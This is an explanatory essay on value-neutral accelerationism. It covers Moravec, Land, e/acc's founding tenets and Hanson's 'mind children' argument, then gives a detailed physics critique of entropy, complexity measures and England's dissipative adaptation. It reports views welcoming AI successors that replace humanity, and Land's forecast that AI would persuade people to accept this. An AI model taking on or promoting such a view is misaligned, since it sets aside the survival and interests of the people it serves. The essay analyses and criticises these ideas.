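# Value-neutral accelerationism: valuing the growth of complexity or entropy whether or not humans survive

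## What the position says and where it comes from

Value-neutral accelerationism is the view that people should not slow or limit the growth of life, intelligence or complexity to preserve humans or human values. Its defenders expect a later kind of being, probably artificial, to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. They think this can be acceptable even if humans go extinct, as long as the growth continues.

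"Value-neutral accelerationism" is a descriptive label, and the people closest to the view use other names. Some belong to effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters favour faster technological growth and justify it partly with thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and disorder. The economist Robin Hanson reached a related position through different reasoning, and he attaches conditions to it.

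Value-neutral accelerationism is neutral only about what humanity's successors value. A successor is any later being, biological or artificial, that takes over humanity's place, such as a remote descendant with altered genes, a mind copied from a human brain, or an AI system that resembles no human. Value-neutral accelerationists set no condition on successors' values, so successors need not love one another, enjoy music, or care that humans once existed. But value-neutral accelerationists do value growth. Someone who was neutral about growth too would have no reason to prefer a galaxy full of thinking machines to a galaxy of bare rock, and so no reason to accelerate anything.

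Accelerationists still hold one value fixed, but they do not all choose the same one. Energy use, intelligence, consciousness and the size of civilisation all appear in their writing, sometimes within a single sentence, though one could increase while another did not.

### Predicting, permitting and endorsing

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is a prediction that something will replace humanity. The second is that people do no wrong by letting that happen. The third is an endorsement of replacement as good, or at least better than humans staying in charge forever.

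A person can easily accept the prediction and reject the rest of the position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and he concludes that governments should shut AI research down. Hanson, who disagrees with him, quotes the forecast in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*.

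Permission without endorsement is just as ordinary. A couple who built a family firm may think their children are entitled to close it and still hope they won't. Endorsement is in slight tension with prediction, because anyone certain that replacement will come on schedule has no reason to try to speed it up. Calls to accelerate replacement make sense only if people can affect at least its pace.

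Moving from one of these claims to another requires a further premise. A person who goes from "this will happen" to "this would be good" has to add that the processes now under way lead to good outcomes, which is already a claim about value.

A second distinction is between extinction with and without successors. In extinction without successors, the human species ends and nothing descended from it or made by it carries on. A large enough asteroid would cause this. Value-neutral accelerationists have as much reason as anyone to call that a disaster, since the growth they value would also stop, at least on Earth. This separates them from people who think the world would be better off without humans. The accelerationists are prepared to accept extinction with successors, where the species ends but something humans produced continues.

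That second category includes both a future in which people have fewer and fewer children over several centuries while machines take over the work, and one in which machines kill everybody in an afternoon. It may even include futures in which nobody dies, as the earliest of the writers below imagined.

### Moravec and Land

Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would match human beings within forty years. The title reflects his view of the robots as offspring.

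Moravec's argument starts from the fact that humans inherit both DNA and culture, a growing stock of information kept outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still depends on human bodies to maintain it, but machines do more of that maintenance every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next without needing human biology. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover", in which DNA loses an evolutionary race. In his 1989 essay *After Life*, he described the same event as culture breaking free of its Darwinian roots, after which "our descendents" would design still smarter progeny.

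Moravec described extinction with successors. He wrote that the human race would be "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny", but insisted in the same passage that this was not oblivion. Near the end of the book he went beyond forecasting and urged humans to guide evolution. He borrowed Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution as a blind watchmaker, argued that humans have now acquired partial sight, and wanted them to help the watchmaker see further.

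Many of the people in Moravec's future would not die. He imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a machine. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of Moravec's book for The New Yorker, the poet and critic Brad Leithauser (1989) suggested that on the day man makes himself immortal he may also make himself extinct, because every individual would survive but the species, as a kind of mortal animal, would disappear. Leithauser took his title from a remark of Moravec's, and complained that the book said too little about the darker moral and psychological side of the future it described.

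The English philosopher Nick Land offered a much less comforting version. He taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a group of graduate students, artists and theorists. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) recounts that the group treated genetics, markets and thermodynamics as examples of the same kind of process, one that regulates and accelerates itself. In 1994 Land gave a talk called "Meltdown", best known for the line "Nothing human makes it out of the near future." In the talk, a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth as trade and technology speed each other up, markets learn to manufacture intelligence, and social order crumbles.

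Benjamin Noys, a critic of the idea, coined the word "accelerationism" later, in 2008. According to The New Yorker, he meant it for Land's vision of capitalism as an unstoppable force, but e-flux, an art and theory journal, quotes him applying it to French thinkers of the 1970s who wanted to break through capitalism's limits by turning it against itself. Leftists and then neo-Nazis adopted the term, meaning quite different things by it. Land had left academia by then. He resurfaced in Shanghai, moved sharply to the right, and in 2012 published "The Dark Enlightenment", an attack on democracy that made him a central figure of the online far right. Monica Sobchak reports in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* that the investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint".

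Land mostly makes predictions, though he clearly relishes them. At a gathering in San Francisco in early 2026, the musician Grimes asked him whether people could still direct the machines towards human ends. He replied that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe was more beautiful. If that forecast is right, human values would not survive even as a basis for objecting.

### The e/acc founding text

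Effective accelerationism grew out of late-night audio chats on Twitter during the Covid pandemic. In *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), Asparouhova describes the participants as engineers, many at large technology companies, who found their employers timid and bureaucratic and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. One of them, "Beff Jezos", announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022 and later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible and has many members who worry about catastrophe from AI.

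Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. Verdon had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic. Introducing him in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman said the company seeks to build physics-based computing hardware for AI. Verdon remains the movement's best-known advocate, and he was still explaining its physics in a 2026 interview, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*.

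The movement's position is harder to pin down. Fortune (2023) reported that its adherents consider pushing technology forward, almost regardless of the consequences, the only ethically justifiable course. Yet according to Asparouhova, Verdon and a co-founder who goes by "Bayeslord" have said repeatedly that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles seem to want little more than nuclear power and fewer regulations. Verdon calls e/acc a framework that others can copy and change, as programmers fork software. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) welcomes this and sees the movement as a revival of extropianism, a technological optimism of the 1990s. Value-neutral accelerationism therefore shouldn't be attributed to everyone who uses the label, though the founders' own theory comes much closer to it.

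They set out that theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points on Verdon's Substack newsletter. Studio Dirt dates the earliest of the movement's canonical texts there to July 2022. The points build on one another, starting with physics.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as the energy in sunlight or in a log. Entropy is a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's visible state, and in an isolated system it almost never falls. Burning the log spends free energy and raises entropy. The physicist Jeremy England has hypothesised that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends towards arrangements whose history involved absorbing and dissipating a lot of work, which he calls dissipative adaptation. The e/acc founders draw on this to claim that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more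 free energy and converts it to more entropy. Living things do this, and more living things do it faster, which the founders say explains why life replicates. They treat evolution as a special case of the same principle.

Intelligence is the next step in the argument. An organism that can spot useful patterns in its surroundings gets more resources, and it can adapt within its lifetime, whereas evolution takes many generations. The founders suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale and organisation.

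In the founders' account, people form larger units such as firms and states, called "meta-organisms", which compete for resources under capitalism. Money and materials flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. The founders regard capitalism as a form of intelligence because it finds energy and puts it to use, and they credit Land with stressing this idea earlier. They also argue against central control, drawing on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety, that regulators work from crude models and poor information, and that a mistake or a corrupt official at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below.

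The earlier steps in the argument are claims about how the world works, but the conclusion is advice that people should help the process along. The founders speak of following the "will of the universe", by which they mean working with the thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations that extract ever more free energy.

The position gives human beings no special status. According to the *Notes*, e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", where a substrate is the material a mind runs on. The founders contrast this with transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings, and some of them, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. Their reasons are partly practical, since most free energy lies beyond the solar system and they think minds will have to leave biology behind to reach it. They also compare attachment to the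 human form with the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe, and say that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared the species that descended from it.

The founders predict that higher forms of intelligence will win out, and they endorse the growth without making human survival a condition of it. They do not call human extinction good here. They also do not require successors to be conscious, though they seem to care about this, since they write of carrying "the light of consciousness" to the stars. They trust selection to favor conscious successors, and say that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a disadvantage and need not worry anyone.

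### Hanson's route

Hanson's argument doesn't rely on thermodynamics. He worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 before becoming an economist, and in 2006 he and Yudkowsky started the blog Overcoming Bias, an ancestor of today's forums on AI risk. His view of AI successors long predates e/acc. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, Hanson (2012) took a passage by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about machines that might outcompete and destroy humanity, and replaced "AI" with "descendant". He argued that the passage read just as well that way and that the details about machines were mostly irrelevant, since any generation may live alongside later ones that are more powerful and want different things.

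He returned to the point on Overcoming Bias in 2023, arguing that we should expect by default that our descendants will not share our values, with or without AI. He asked whether it can matter so much that some of them come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting.

In his Quillette essay from the same year, Hanson argues that AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines a gene broadly, as any part of a person that codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and argues that most human "genes" in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now building AIs that express and value human things such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and he expects those AIs will tend to pass these traits on to the AIs they help build. In his view, this makes them our descendants, and natural selection favours creatures that side with their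 descendants, even very strange ones. He concludes chiefly that humans should let these "mind children", a phrase he credits to Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, adapt and choose what they become. He made the fuller argument, based on how far human values have already shifted over history, in other writings.

Hanson's reasoning depends on ancestry, while the e/acc founders' argument from physics does not. He gives the example of people leaving Earth to settle in space. Before any settlers exist, he says, it is a mistake to keep everyone at home for fear that the settlers' children will one day dominate, because those children would be ours too. Once two populations exist side by side, it might make sense to promote one's own. If a machine civilisation from another star, better than humanity at capturing free energy, set about replacing us, Hanson's argument would therefore allow humans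 to fight it, whereas the e/acc argument gives them no reason to.

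## What entropy, complexity and growth measure

An alien machine civilisation could be better than humanity at capturing free energy by one measure and worse by another. It could draw more power in total but less per kilogram of its own mass, or it could draw more by both measures and use all of it to heat rocks. Physicists and computer scientists have exact definitions for several of the quantities that accelerationists invoke, and short calculations show how often these quantities rank the same systems differently.

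### Entropy

Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the system's visible state, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Physicists often express entropy in multiples of k.

Imagine a grid of 100 squares that holds 50 specks of cream and 50 of coffee, and an observer who can see only how many specks of cream are in the top half. If all 50 are there, only one arrangement fits, so W = 1 and the entropy is zero. If one speck of cream has swapped places with one of coffee, 50 × 50 = 2,500 arrangements fit, and the entropy is about 7.8k. With 25 specks of cream in each half, W is roughly 1.6 × 10²⁸ and the entropy is about 65k. Random shuffling nearly always produces a split close to even, because nearly all the arrangements have one.

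A system's free energy is F = E − TS, where E is its energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. If entropy rises while energy and temperature stay fixed, the system can do less work.

The amount of entropy a thing has is different from the rate at which it produces more. Something that gives off P watts of heat at a temperature of T kelvin sends out entropy at a rate of about P/T. A human body, at 100 watts and 310 kelvin, sends out about 0.3 joules per kelvin each second. *Entropy, Gravity, and an Apparent Violation of the Second Law* (2026) gives the Sun's output as 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and its surface temperature as roughly 5,800 kelvin, so the Sun sends out around 7 × 10²² joules per kelvin each second.

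The same energy carries away more entropy if it leaves at a lower temperature. In a 2025 episode of his podcast Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll explains that for every photon of sunlight the Earth receives, it sends about 20 infrared photons back into space, which together carry roughly 20 times the entropy. He adds that the lifeless Moon also takes in sunlight and radiates it away.

Black holes have far more entropy than anything else of the same mass. Jacob Bekenstein proposed that they have entropy, and Stephen Hawking derived the exact amount, S = 4πkGM²/ħc, where k is the Boltzmann constant, G the gravitational constant, M the mass, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. A black hole of one solar mass has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷k, or 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ joules per kelvin, the units *Hawking for everyone* (2024) uses.

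*A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) cites entropies between 11k and 21k per baryon (a proton or neutron) for stars like the Sun. The Sun contains about 1.2 × 10⁵⁷ baryons, so its entropy is roughly 2 × 10⁵⁸k. Crushing it into a black hole would multiply that about five billion billion times, to about 10⁷⁷k. If the Sun instead shines for ten billion years, it emits only about 10⁶³k, some fourteen orders of magnitude less than the black hole would have.

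A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, so one big black hole has more entropy than several small ones with the same total mass. Egan and Lineweaver estimate that all the stars in the observable universe have an entropy of around 10⁸¹k, about as much as a single black hole of a hundred solar masses would have. They estimate that the supermassive black holes at the centres of galaxies together have about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴k, nearly all the entropy of the observable universe.

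### Energy per kilogram and energy in total

In *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015), the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by energy rate density, the power flowing through a system divided by its mass. He gave up on using entropy and information because he found them too hard to define and measure consistently.

A 70-kilogram human body running on 100 watts has an energy rate density of about 1.4 watts per kilogram. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts from a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, or 0.00019 watts per kilogram, which is lower by a factor of about 7,500. But the Sun's total output is nearly 4 × 10²⁴ times a person's, and matching it would take about 45 Earth masses of human bodies.

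Chaisson gets 2 watts per kilogram by assuming a lighter person who eats somewhat more. He says that the values for human beings and modern society are roughly a million times those of stars and galaxies, but by his own figures a person's value is 10,000 times the Sun's and society's is 250,000 times the Sun's. His figure for society, 50 watts per kilogram, seems to include the energy that cars and furnaces burn but leave out their weight. He starts from the 19 trillion watts that 7.3 billion people used, and at 50 watts per kilogram that implies a total mass of about 52 kilograms per person.

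Chaisson offers energy rate density, the power flowing through a system per kilogram, as a rough stand-in for complexity across cosmic history, and it does seem to put stars, animals and societies in a sensible broad order. According to him, sophisticated machines such as cars, computers and aircraft can reach ten times society's value. Cruder appliances can score even higher. A one-kilogram, two-kilowatt kettle scores 2,000 watts per kilogram, while a human brain, at about 20 watts and 1.4 kilograms, scores 14. Energy rate density would make a terrible goal, since maximizing it would favor kettles over brains.

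The Kardashev scale, proposed by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev in 1964, ranks civilisations by total energy use. In the version most people now use, a Type I civilisation uses power comparable to the sunlight that reaches its planet, Type II the output of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous score, K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, with P in watts, so each whole step means ten billion times more power. At 19 trillion watts, humanity scores 0.73.

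If people learned to do everything they do now with a tenth of the energy, their score on Kardashev's scale would fall to 0.63. Greater efficiency counts as decline unless people use the saved energy to do more. An uninhabited star already puts out as much power as a Type II civilisation uses, so applying the scale requires some prior idea of what counts as using energy. Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) sets Kardashev's scale beside one from the cosmologist John Barrow, who ranked civilisations by the size of the smallest things they can manipulate. A civilisation could climb Barrow's scale without using any more energy.

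### Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth

Researchers have never agreed on a formula for complexity. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the journalist John Horgan mentioned a list of 31 definitions in 1995. Even within biology, obvious measures such as genome size and gene count give strange results. By Chaisson's count, the human genome has 3.2 billion base pairs, compared with 17 billion for wheat and 133 billion for a lungfish. An apple has more than twice as many genes as a person.

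One of the most precise definitions of complexity comes from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For a billion zeros, K(x) is very low because a one-line program can print them. The shortest program for a billion random digits usually has to contain all the digits, so K(x) is about as large as it can be for a string of that length.

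Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, as a counting argument shows. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than n, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program. Random noise has maximal Kolmogorov complexity, and the text of *Hamlet* has less than the same number of letters typed at random, because English contains patterns that a program can use.

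No program can compute K(x) for every string. Trying all short programs fails because some keep running, and no general method can determine whether they will ever stop. In practice, researchers compress the string with ordinary software and use the size of the compressed file as an upper limit.

The physicist Charles Bennett wanted a measure that would be low for noise as well as for blank repetition. His logical depth is, roughly, the time that the shortest program for x takes to run. To keep the result from hanging on one freakish program, the usual definition takes the fastest program whose length is within some small margin c of the minimum:

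depth(x) = min { running time of p : p outputs x and length(p) ≤ K(x) + c }

A billion zeros are shallow, and so are a billion random digits, because printing a stored list is quick. A complete table of the best move in every chess position would probably be very deep. A short program could contain the rules of chess and search every line of play to produce the table, but it would take an extremely long time to run.

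In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Carroll and Lauren Ouellette point out that logical depth is very hard to estimate. They also doubt that people mean running time when they call something complex, since short, fast programs can produce intricate patterns. Another measure they consider, sophistication, counts only the non-random part of the shortest description. Some strings have very high sophistication, but anything that develops from a simple starting state by a simple rule, even a partly random one, will almost certainly have very little. They conclude that sophistication never becomes large in a coffee cup or similar physical systems.

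### The coffee automaton

In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson recounts that Carroll asked at a conference why the complexity of physical systems seems to rise and then fall. The early universe was hot, dense and smooth, and the far future will be cold and empty. Both states are easy to describe, and galaxies, planets and living things exist only in between, while entropy rises the whole time.

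Aaronson and colleagues tried to reproduce this in a simulated cup of coffee, a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In one version, each cell holds a single particle, and at every step the program swaps one neighbouring pair of unlike particles. In the other, the cream particles wander independently, and any number of them can share a cell.

The team estimated entropy by recording the contents of every cell and measuring the size of the compressed file. To measure what they call apparent complexity, they first blurred the picture, replacing each cell with the average of the square around it and rounding the result to mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed. Then they compressed the blurred version. Blurring removes the fine speckle that makes noise hard to compress, so a fully mixed cup has low apparent complexity.

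Entropy rose and levelled off in both versions, while apparent complexity rose to a peak and then fell. The height of the peak grew in proportion to the width of the grid, and the time taken to reach it grew in proportion to the number of cells. But the team suspected that rounding was creating false detail wherever an average lay close to the boundary between two shades, so they repeated the test with seven shades and a correction that evened out each row. The peak flattened for the independent particles but remained for the swapping ones. This looked like good evidence that interaction between particles produces complexity.

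A few days after the paper went online, Brent Werness, a probability theorist at the University of Washington, found that the swapping model never becomes complex either. Aaronson explained on his blog that this follows from a 2009 mathematical result, and that the remaining hump most likely came from the same rounding problem. He stood by the measure and the general idea that complexity rises and then falls, but said the paper had used a bad example.

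According to Carroll, the team has since found a better model, the "tectonic" model, in which whole blocks of cells slide together, as if someone were stirring the cup. Apparent complexity does rise and fall in this model. The team had not yet published the revised paper when he described the model in 2025. He suspects that large-scale, coordinated motion is what matters, and notes that gravity supplies it in the real universe. So entropy can go from its minimum to its maximum without anything complex appearing on the way.

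In *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*, Ruijgrok (2026) finds that complexity rises and falls even under simple diffusion, but he uses a weaker measure. He models the cup as a single column and counts the bands of different shade from top to bottom. The count starts at 2, climbs to 12 and ends at 1. He allowed only 12 shades, so the count peaks when the column is a smooth gradient from white to black. Aaronson and colleagues would class that gradient as simple, because a short formula describes it.

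Aaronson's comments under his post bear directly on e/acc. He pointed out that when cream particles wander independently, the rate at which the system uses up free energy should rise, peak and fall, yet no interesting structure ever forms. A system can also have plenty of structure while its free energy goes unused.

### What a strict maximiser would build

A quick way to test whether one of these quantities captures what people value is to imagine an agent that maximises it and ignores everything else, though nobody in the movement proposes maximising a single quantity in this way.

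| Quantity | What a strict maximiser would build |
|---|---|
| Total entropy | The largest possible black holes, fed with everything within reach |
| Entropy production rate | The same black holes, as fast as possible; failing that, huge fires whose heat escapes at low temperature |
| Energy rate density | Very light devices with enormous power running through them |
| Total energy use (Kardashev) | Collectors around every star, wired to anything that draws power |
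| Kolmogorov complexity | Storage filled with random digits |
| Logical depth | Machines that finish extremely long calculations and store the answers, whether or not anyone reads them |
| Apparent complexity | Random blotches just large enough to survive the blurring |

These projects would compete for the same matter. A star that has fallen into a black hole can no longer power solar collectors, and a memory full of random digits has no room for the results of a long calculation. The work might require intelligent builders, but none of the seven quantities gives a reason to keep them once it is finished.

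Critics of e/acc have focused on the first row. In a LessWrong discussion of *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, one contributor calls a morality of "thou shalt make black holes" dumb and refuses to follow it. The contributor concedes that there is an enormous barrier to turning the Earth into a black hole, even though a black hole would have more entropy. That barrier affects what is likely to happen, but someone who valued entropy would see it as an engineering problem to solve.

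Total entropy has another drawback as a goal. In the standard cosmology Carroll describes, the observable universe ends up nearly empty, with an entropy of about 10¹²²k, whatever people do. They could at most change how quickly it gets there.

### Entropy or utility

The e/acc founders are ambiguous about which quantity they mean. In the opening physics of the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they describe turning free energy "to more entropy" and call doing this faster "more optimal". Later, when they discuss the "will of the universe", they want civilisations to convert free energy "to utility at grander and grander scales".

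Entropy and utility are different. A forest fire and a hospital both turn free energy into entropy, and the fire does it faster. Physics has no formula for utility, and the founders don't define it. Economists use the word for how well an outcome satisfies somebody's preferences. To use it that way, the founders would have to say whose preferences count. They seem to mean something closer to usefulness for survival and growth, and at one point they write "utility/energy" as if the two were interchangeable.

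The most charitable reading is that the founders' aim is organised intelligence that lasts, and that entropy is a by-product. The *Notes* offer good support for this, describing life and intelligence as a "very special state of matter" that people should try to maintain. Carroll draws a similar contrast between a fire and a living creature. Both use up free energy, but the creature uses it in an orderly way, to repair itself and to learn.

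On this reading, e/acc gives no reason to build black holes for their entropy or to fill memories with noise. But it also can't measure progress by a simple thermodynamic score. If free energy is the limited supply that keeps intelligence going, burning it sooner leaves less for later, and a civilisation that wanted to last might cover its stars and ration their fuel. Two civilisations could use equal amounts of energy while one supported a trillion thinking beings and the other a single machine copying itself. To prefer one of them, an accelerationist would have to say what kind of organisation matters and how to weigh lasting against growing, and neither answer follows from the formulas above.

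## Whether physics favours more life and intelligence

The e/acc founders start from the factual claim that physics makes a future exponentially more likely if matter captures and uses up more free energy in it. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they derive this from what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem" and from Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation. The theorem is sound and much of England's mathematics has held up, but they support a far weaker claim than the one the founders make.

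### The Crooks theorem

A film of a cup smashing on the floor looks absurd in reverse, although the laws that govern each atom work equally well in both directions. The shards could in principle draw heat from the floor and leap back together, but they never do, because an enormous number of atoms would all have to push in the right direction at the right moment. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published an exact relation between how improbable such a reversal is and how much heat the forward process gives off.

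The simplest case is a small system in contact with surroundings so large that their temperature T stays fixed. A microstate is one exact arrangement of the system's particles. At equilibrium, the probability p of a microstate with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, and jumps from microstate i to microstate j happen exactly as often as jumps back:

p(i) × π(i→j) = p(j) × π(j→i)

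Here π(i→j) is the probability that a system now in i will be in j after some set time. Whatever energy the system loses in the jump enters the surroundings as heat, Q. Rearranging therefore gives

π(i→j) / π(j→i) = e^(Q/kT)

At body temperature, kT is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A jump that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable as the jump back.

Crooks showed that the same rule holds for entire histories, and for systems that an outside force keeps pushing, such as a fluid that someone is stirring. The probability of a path through many microstates, divided by the probability of the same path in reverse, is again e^(Q/kT), with Q now the heat released along the whole forward path. (For the reverse path, the outside force has to run backwards too.)

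The theorem compares a process with its reversal but doesn't determine whether the process will happen. A boulder on a ledge, for example, would release a lot of heat by falling, but it may still sit there for a million years.

### England's inequality

Nobody can follow every atom in a bacterium. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, therefore applied Crooks's result to conditions that an observer could recognise, such as "one healthy bacterium in the broth" (condition I) and "two healthy bacteria in the broth" (condition II). He averaged over all the microscopic paths from I to II, used the fact that eˣ is never less than 1 + x, and arrived at

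β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ln[π(II→I) / π(I→II)] + ΔS_int ≥ 0

The symbols mean the following:

- β is 1/kT.
- ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat released on the way from I to II, so β⟨ΔQ⟩ is the entropy that the surroundings gain, in multiples of k.
- π(I→II) is the probability that a system that starts in I is in II after a set time.
- π(II→I) is the probability that, after a further interval of the same length, the system is back in I.
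- ΔS_int is the change in the system's own entropy, also in multiples of k.

If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and the inequality reduces to the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy does not fall on average. If the forward change is more probable than the reverse, total entropy must rise on average. Suppose a process releases 10 kT of heat and leaves the system's own entropy unchanged. The forward change can then be at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the reverse. If the forward change has a probability of one half, the reverse must have a probability of at least about 1 in 44,000.

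This is an upper limit, and a process can fall far short of it. An electric heater in an empty room releases plenty of heat and builds nothing. The inequality sets the minimum dissipation needed for a change that is hard to undo, but that much dissipation doesn't guarantee the change.

England then considered a replicator that makes copies of itself at a rate g, where each copy falls back into its original ingredients at a rate δ. For each copy made, the inequality becomes

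βΔq + Δs_int ≥ ln(g/δ)

where Δq is the heat released and Δs_int the internal entropy change. If two replicators are alike in everything except heat, the one that gives off more has the potential to grow faster. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's underlying relation by a different route and draws the same consequence. This is as close as the 2013 paper comes to the e/acc founders' view that faster entropy production is "more optimal".

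But a replicator can also raise its maximum possible growth rate by being less durable. England compared RNA with DNA. An experimental RNA molecule doubled in an hour, and the relevant bond in RNA lasts about four years. From these figures he calculated that the copying must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The reaction releases about 10. The same bond in DNA lasts about 30 million years, so DNA copying itself at that speed by the same reaction would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than the reaction supplies. England concluded more generally that a replicator can succeed by being simpler and more prone to fall apart.

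His best-known calculation concerns *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that can divide every 20 minutes. A dividing cell gives off about 3.5 × 10¹¹ kT of heat, or 1.5 billionths of a joule. To calculate the least heat that division must release, England needed the probability that one of the two bacteria would turn back into the food it came from. He instead used the probability of an event he took to be more likely, that all 1.6 billion peptide bonds, which hold the cell's proteins together, would break spontaneously. Each bond lasts around 600 years. The minimum came out at 6.7 × 10¹⁰ kT, so the bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum. In his 2012 draft, England had put this at less than three times, using a cruder estimate of how the bonds would break.

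England was impressed by how little heat the bacterium wastes, and MIT News reported the result as showing that its replication is nearly as efficient as possible. This is in tension with the *Notes*, because a bacterium that gave off a hundred times as much heat for the same growth would convert free energy to entropy faster, but biologists would consider it worse. England added that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat. The speed of its chemical reactions probably limits its growth.

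Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality but rejects England's use of it for replicators, because bacteria leave debris when they die rather than turning back into sugar and oxygen. Putting their death rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation into the formula lowers the minimum heat for making a bacterium to 7.6 kT, less than a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. The real figure is more than 40 billion times higher, so the bound is too low to be useful to biologists.

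Kolchinsky also argues that England's replicator could not exist. Any chemical route by which a lone replicator breaks down into its ingredients must also run in reverse, making replicators from ingredients without a parent. If that route caused most deaths, it would also cause most births, so the molecule would hardly count as a replicator. Real organisms avoid this contradiction because they die by a different process from the one that made them. But two separate processes can have any rates, so no universal law connects the heat released by reproduction with growth and death.

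### What dissipative adaptation predicts

The founders rely on a later paper for the word "exponentially". Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, imagine a collection of particles that starts in condition I while some outside force, the drive, does work on it. They ask which of two later conditions, II or III, is more likely. With some simplifying assumptions, they get

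ln[π(I→II) / π(I→III)] = ΔA + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III. (The letters A and R are shorthand for longer expressions in the paper.)

A measures how close the particles are to thermal equilibrium within each outcome, and being closer makes an outcome more likely. R is the logarithm of the probability of going back to I, counting only returns that look like a normal forward path in reverse. Being easy to leave also makes an outcome more likely, because a low barrier speeds up travel in both directions. A system therefore reaches nearby, accessible arrangements first.

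Ψ is the average work dissipated on the way to the outcome, in units of kT. Φ measures how much that dissipation varies between paths, giving the most weight to paths that dissipate little. Other things being equal, an outcome is therefore more likely if the system reliably absorbs and dissipates a lot of work in reaching it.

So "exponentially" has a real basis. If II and III are otherwise identical and the path to II dissipates 10 kT more, II is about 22,000 times as likely. But if II is also harder to get back from, so that its R is lower by 12, the total is −2 and III is about seven times as likely as II. The founders mention dissipation but not the factors that can outweigh it.

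Perunov and colleagues give a toy example in which dissipation does determine which way a particle tends to jump. The particle sits in the middle of three equal-energy states, with a barrier of height ΔE on each side. An external drive raises and lowers the left-hand state and its barrier together, so the particle always needs the same energy to jump back from either side. When both are lowest, a jump to the left is e^(ΔE/2kT) times as likely as a jump to the right. For a barrier of 10 kT, it is about 150 times as likely, and each leftward jump releases 5 kT of heat. But the researchers call the general idea that matter moves towards more dissipation "too simple to be true".

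In another version, two barriers that move out of step connect the same pair of states. Some jumps release heat and others absorb it, so the average dissipation is zero. Larger swings slow the jumps but don't change the average dissipation.

The e/acc reading's most serious error is about when energy is dissipated. Ψ measures the work dissipated on the way to an outcome, and the outcome itself may use very little energy. Perunov and colleagues give the example of a wine glass that resonates with a sung note until it shatters. The glass absorbs a lot of energy from the sound, and the shards absorb hardly any. While a system remains in a steady state, Ψ and Φ cancel exactly, however much energy it uses, so a furnace that burns steadily for a century does not become more probable by burning.

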